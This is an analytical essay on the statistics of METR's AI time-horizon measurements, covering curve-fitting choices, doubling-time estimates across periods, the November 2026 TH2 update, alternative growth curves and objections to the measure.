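Until March 2026, METR's fitting software mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the quantity it was maximising, which made every curve slightly too flat. This lengthened the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to shorten it for weak ones, so the trend came out too steep. Fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and adds six days to the two-point doubling time in the table. METR published its January doubling times before the fix, so they are probably slightly too short.

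The logistic curve has another problem that METR has not removed. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail them. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ten times as much to the fit's loss as a failure on one with a predicted rate of 50%, since −log 0.001 is 6.9 and −log 0.5 is 0.69. These failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. A few very long tasks would pull the curve back down, but TH1.1 has none over 30 hours.

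As a test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Only Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task set, showed a substantial drop in its 50% horizon.

METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Some capped success at 99.5%, some used curves that fall more gradually, and some assumed no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for older models generally changed less.

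To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same steepness (β) for every model gave the best predictions. METR had first tried pulling each model's β towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. Each model has too few informative tasks for a reliable estimate of its own β, so estimating it separately mostly adds noise.

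The effect of the shared curve also overlaps with that of the correction for noisy human times. The shared curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours, and the noise correction then removes only another 6%. Across the four curves for which METR could compute a corrected horizon, the corrected horizons range from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. With a single β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two have the same doubling time and comparing them provides no additional check.

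Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, re-estimated the doubling time using isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. For 18 models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the 50% horizon doubled every 130 days and the 80% horizon every 111 days, compared with 121 days for both using the logistic curve. Changing the curve therefore changed the doubling time by less than 10%, in a direction that depended on the success rate. The isotonic curve also predicted held-out results about 8% better.

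### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on all 228 TH1.1 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f, which is the same for every model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − βf(log t)

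Here a is the AI model's ability, and f converts a task's human time into its difficulty for AI. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Their statistical models predicted held-out tasks better than a logistic curve with shared steepness on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

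Equal multiples of time can therefore require different gains in ability. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They point out that METR fits the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't build the growth in. They also found that each model's estimated ability, suitably rescaled, matches METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own improved horizons match METR's less closely, probably because METR's straight line uses a model's results on every task, which smooths over the flat band. METR's graph may therefore measure ability better than it measures the length of task a model can do.

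The flat band affects the doubling time most in fits that start with GPT-4, whose horizon of about four minutes is inside it. In Gulyas's isotonic fits, which don't smooth the band over, the horizon rises from 3.7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 46.5 minutes for o1-preview in September. Part of this jump of 3.7 doublings in five months is probably due to tasks getting only a little harder across that range. A trend fitted to 2024 alone could easily overstate the rate of progress as a result. The six-year trend is less affected because it starts well below the band and ends well above it.

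Nguyen and Fithian also warn that f may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. If f flattens again, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in ability, and if it steepens, they could stall while models keep getting better.

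## Checks that change the period and the shape of the trend

The choice of starting date can more than halve METR's estimated doubling time, while ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times always changed it by less than 10%. When METR released TH1.1, which has more long tasks than TH1, it fitted a separate line for each of three starting dates.

### Different starting dates

| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
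|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row uses the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for both task sets. METR gives no confidence interval for either doubling time in the last row.

The three periods overlap, so the average since 2019 includes the fast recent years. Comparing successive models gives periods that don't overlap. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling about every 220 days. It then doubled every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling every 113 days.

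Part of the speed-up after GPT-4 may come from the scale of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so a small improvement in ability could raise the time horizon a lot within that range. This can't explain the growth from 60 to 320 minutes, which is entirely above that range.

But nine months is too short for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If we fix Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes, the ends of that interval give doubling times of 182 and 76 days. Estimates for 2024 alone vary almost as much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. Kwa and colleagues found 143 days for 2024 models, and an early version of their analysis gave three months.

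Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025, because it is based on seven frontier models. They did find that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, lies above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). If the old trend still held, a model would be at least that far from the line by chance about six times in a thousand. But o3 could also just be an unusually good model. A test for a change in slope across all the models would be more convincing, but they leave further statistical methods to later work.

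Later models suggest that o3 was not a fluke. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 295 days after o3 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with o3's two hours on TH1.1. That is a doubling every 115 days. With METR's noise-corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, it is still a doubling every 154 days.

Even if the faster pace is real, it may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Developers can expand this training faster than their total computing power only while it is a small part of the total. On this view, a line fitted to data since 2024 reflects a temporary boost, and forecasters should not extend it far.

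### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that TH1.1 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published TH2, an update that added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days) and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

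Faisal gives no starting date for the 3.6-month doubling time, which makes it hard to compare with METR's earlier estimates. At about 110 days, it would be a speed-up from the 131-day doubling time since 2023 but a slowdown from the 89-day one since 2024. It is a little over half the long-run doubling time.

GPT-6 Astra also provides a test of METR's January estimates, since none of them included data from it. The table extends Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 to the day of the update at each estimated rate.

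| Doubling time | Predicted horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 36 hours |
| 89 days | 90 hours |

If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the long-run rate predicts less than half the reported horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

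This test depends heavily on how long the new tasks take humans, and according to Faisal, most of those times are estimates. If the estimates are on average double the true times, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 20 hours, close to what the long-run rate predicts. An error that large would have little effect on the trend since 2019, but it could account for all the apparent acceleration in the past year.

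METR also added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of improvement at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But METR has too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them, so the 3.6-month doubling time is weak evidence about this kind of work.

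Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. According to a separate METR report on Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The METR report measures progress on the ECI, an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. A 3.6-month doubling time does not suggest a similar jump in time horizons, although an average over several years would hide much of one.

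Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, Naam estimates that METR's horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam infers the METR horizons from models' ECI scores, and they concern the level of the horizons rather than their growth. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is weak evidence so far, since four months is only about one doubling at METR's recent pace, but it bears directly on whether the trend holds outside benchmarks.

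### Exponential growth or another curve

A single doubling time describes the whole trend only if growth is exponential. Otherwise, the doubling time depends on the date.

METR's main argument for an exponential curve is that it fits the data well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fit poorly. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it sees no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

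A high R² is weaker evidence for a constant pace than it seems. Suppose the horizon doubles at a steady rate for four years and then twice as fast for two more. With evenly spaced releases and no noise, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon still has an R² of 0.97. So although the exponential's good fit rules out linear growth, the pace could still have doubled partway through.

The case against a hyperbolic curve also seems to depend on the oldest models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared exponential and hyperbolic curves without GPT-2 and GPT-3, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. For the 50% horizon, the criterion only slightly favoured the exponential, giving it 55% of the weight and the hyperbolic curve 45%.

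*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tests more shapes. Moss, its author, fitted the task results and the trend together, rather than estimating each model's horizon first and then drawing a line through the horizons. Moss assumed in turn that models' ability follows one of four curves over time:

- a straight line, which means exponential growth in horizons
- a quadratic, which allows the growth to accelerate
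- a power law, which can bend either way
- a saturating curve, which levels off

All four predicted left-out results about equally well on TH1.1, but their forecasts differ widely. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals. Moss includes 125 years because some forecasters treat it as the horizon an AI system would need to automate coding.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
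|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The one-month dates are probably not comparable with METR's, which use a working month of 167 hours. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, Opus 4.5's horizon would reach 167 hours by about September 2027 and 730 hours, a full calendar month, in mid-2028. The second date is much closer to Moss's.

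Thomas Kwa replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the curves would probably fit the early models badly. Kwa guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss refitted all four curves to the full data and still found little difference between them, but the older models produced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fit well.

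That kink suggests two straight lines, with a faster pace after some point in 2024, as a simpler alternative to continuous acceleration. Moss considered a break around the release of o1 but did not fit one. Whether the recent pace continues matters more for forecasts of the next year or two than whether the trend has a kink or a gentle curve. The 131-day line already comes close to the reported work-week horizon, so GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't require continued acceleration.

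### The forecast of a one-month horizon

For their forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to the data for each source of error. One test resampled the tasks, another the runs and a third the models. A fourth used ten combinations of settings for the success curves, with and without the family weights. A fifth multiplied every human time by a random factor drawn from the spread of the baseliners' actual times.

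With these errors combined, the middle 80% of the dates ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the end. The range is narrow because the time horizon rarely takes more than eight months to double in the perturbed trends.

The choice of period makes a bigger difference than any of these errors. When Kwa and colleagues used only the 2024–2025 trend, half of the probability for when AI reaches a one-month horizon fell in late 2026 or 2027. By a rough calculation, o3's horizon of 110 minutes is 6.5 doublings short of a working month. Those doublings would take until about October 2028 at 196 days each, but only until about November 2026 at 89 days each. That gap of nearly two years is as wide as the paper's 80% range.

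The analysis also leaves out whether the results apply to real work and whether the trend will change, which Kwa and colleagues say account for most of their uncertainty. They expect training for agentic tasks and the automation of AI research to speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. The random changes to human times affect short and long tasks alike, so they don't cover errors that grow with task length.

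The forecast date already looks too late. A 40-hour horizon on 20 November 2026 is just over two doublings short of a working month. Even at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, models would reach a one-month horizon around the end of 2027, before the forecast's 80% range begins. If the human times for the new tasks are twice as long as they should be, the date moves to mid-2028, at the start of the range.

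### Objections to the scale

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% success rate is the wrong standard for comparing models with people. Extrapolating METR's human results to month-long tasks gives people a success rate of about 3%, so a model with a 50% horizon of a month would be far more reliable than they are. The post therefore uses the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one, which gives a doubling time of 1.9 months instead of 6.8.

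METR's reply is that its baseliners had little incentive to finish long tasks. There is also a mathematical problem. If h and β are the model's 50% horizon and steepness, and h′ and β′ are the human ones, the curves cross at a length t* given by

log t* = (β log h − β′ log h′)/(β − β′)

As the steepness of the two curves converges, the denominator approaches zero, and t* can rise sharply even if h barely changes. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and crosses the human curve at 4.5 hours. With a human horizon of 1.5 hours, making GPT-5's curve a fifth flatter would move the crossing point to about 9 hours without changing its 50% horizon. Estimates of each model's steepness are noisy, so much of the movement in t* could be noise.

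The post acknowledges that Opus 4.5's curve is already about as flat as the human one. At that point the measure no longer has a useful doubling time. The measure addresses the reasonable question of when models become more reliable than these particular people, but it doesn't show that the task length at which models succeed half the time is growing any faster.

The other objection, which Lewis (2026) makes in *General capability*, is that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on a benchmark may be a tiny improvement or a huge one. Such a measure can rank models, but it can't show whether capability is growing exponentially or levelling off.

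The best reply to Lewis's objection is that a doubling time doesn't need a scale of capability. Hours of human work have equal intervals and a true zero, so "twice as long" has a definite meaning, and the claim that the time horizon doubles every seven months can be true or false whatever capability is. The objection still applies to anyone who treats each doubling as an equal step in ability. The flat range between 2 and 30 minutes is a measured example of unequal steps.
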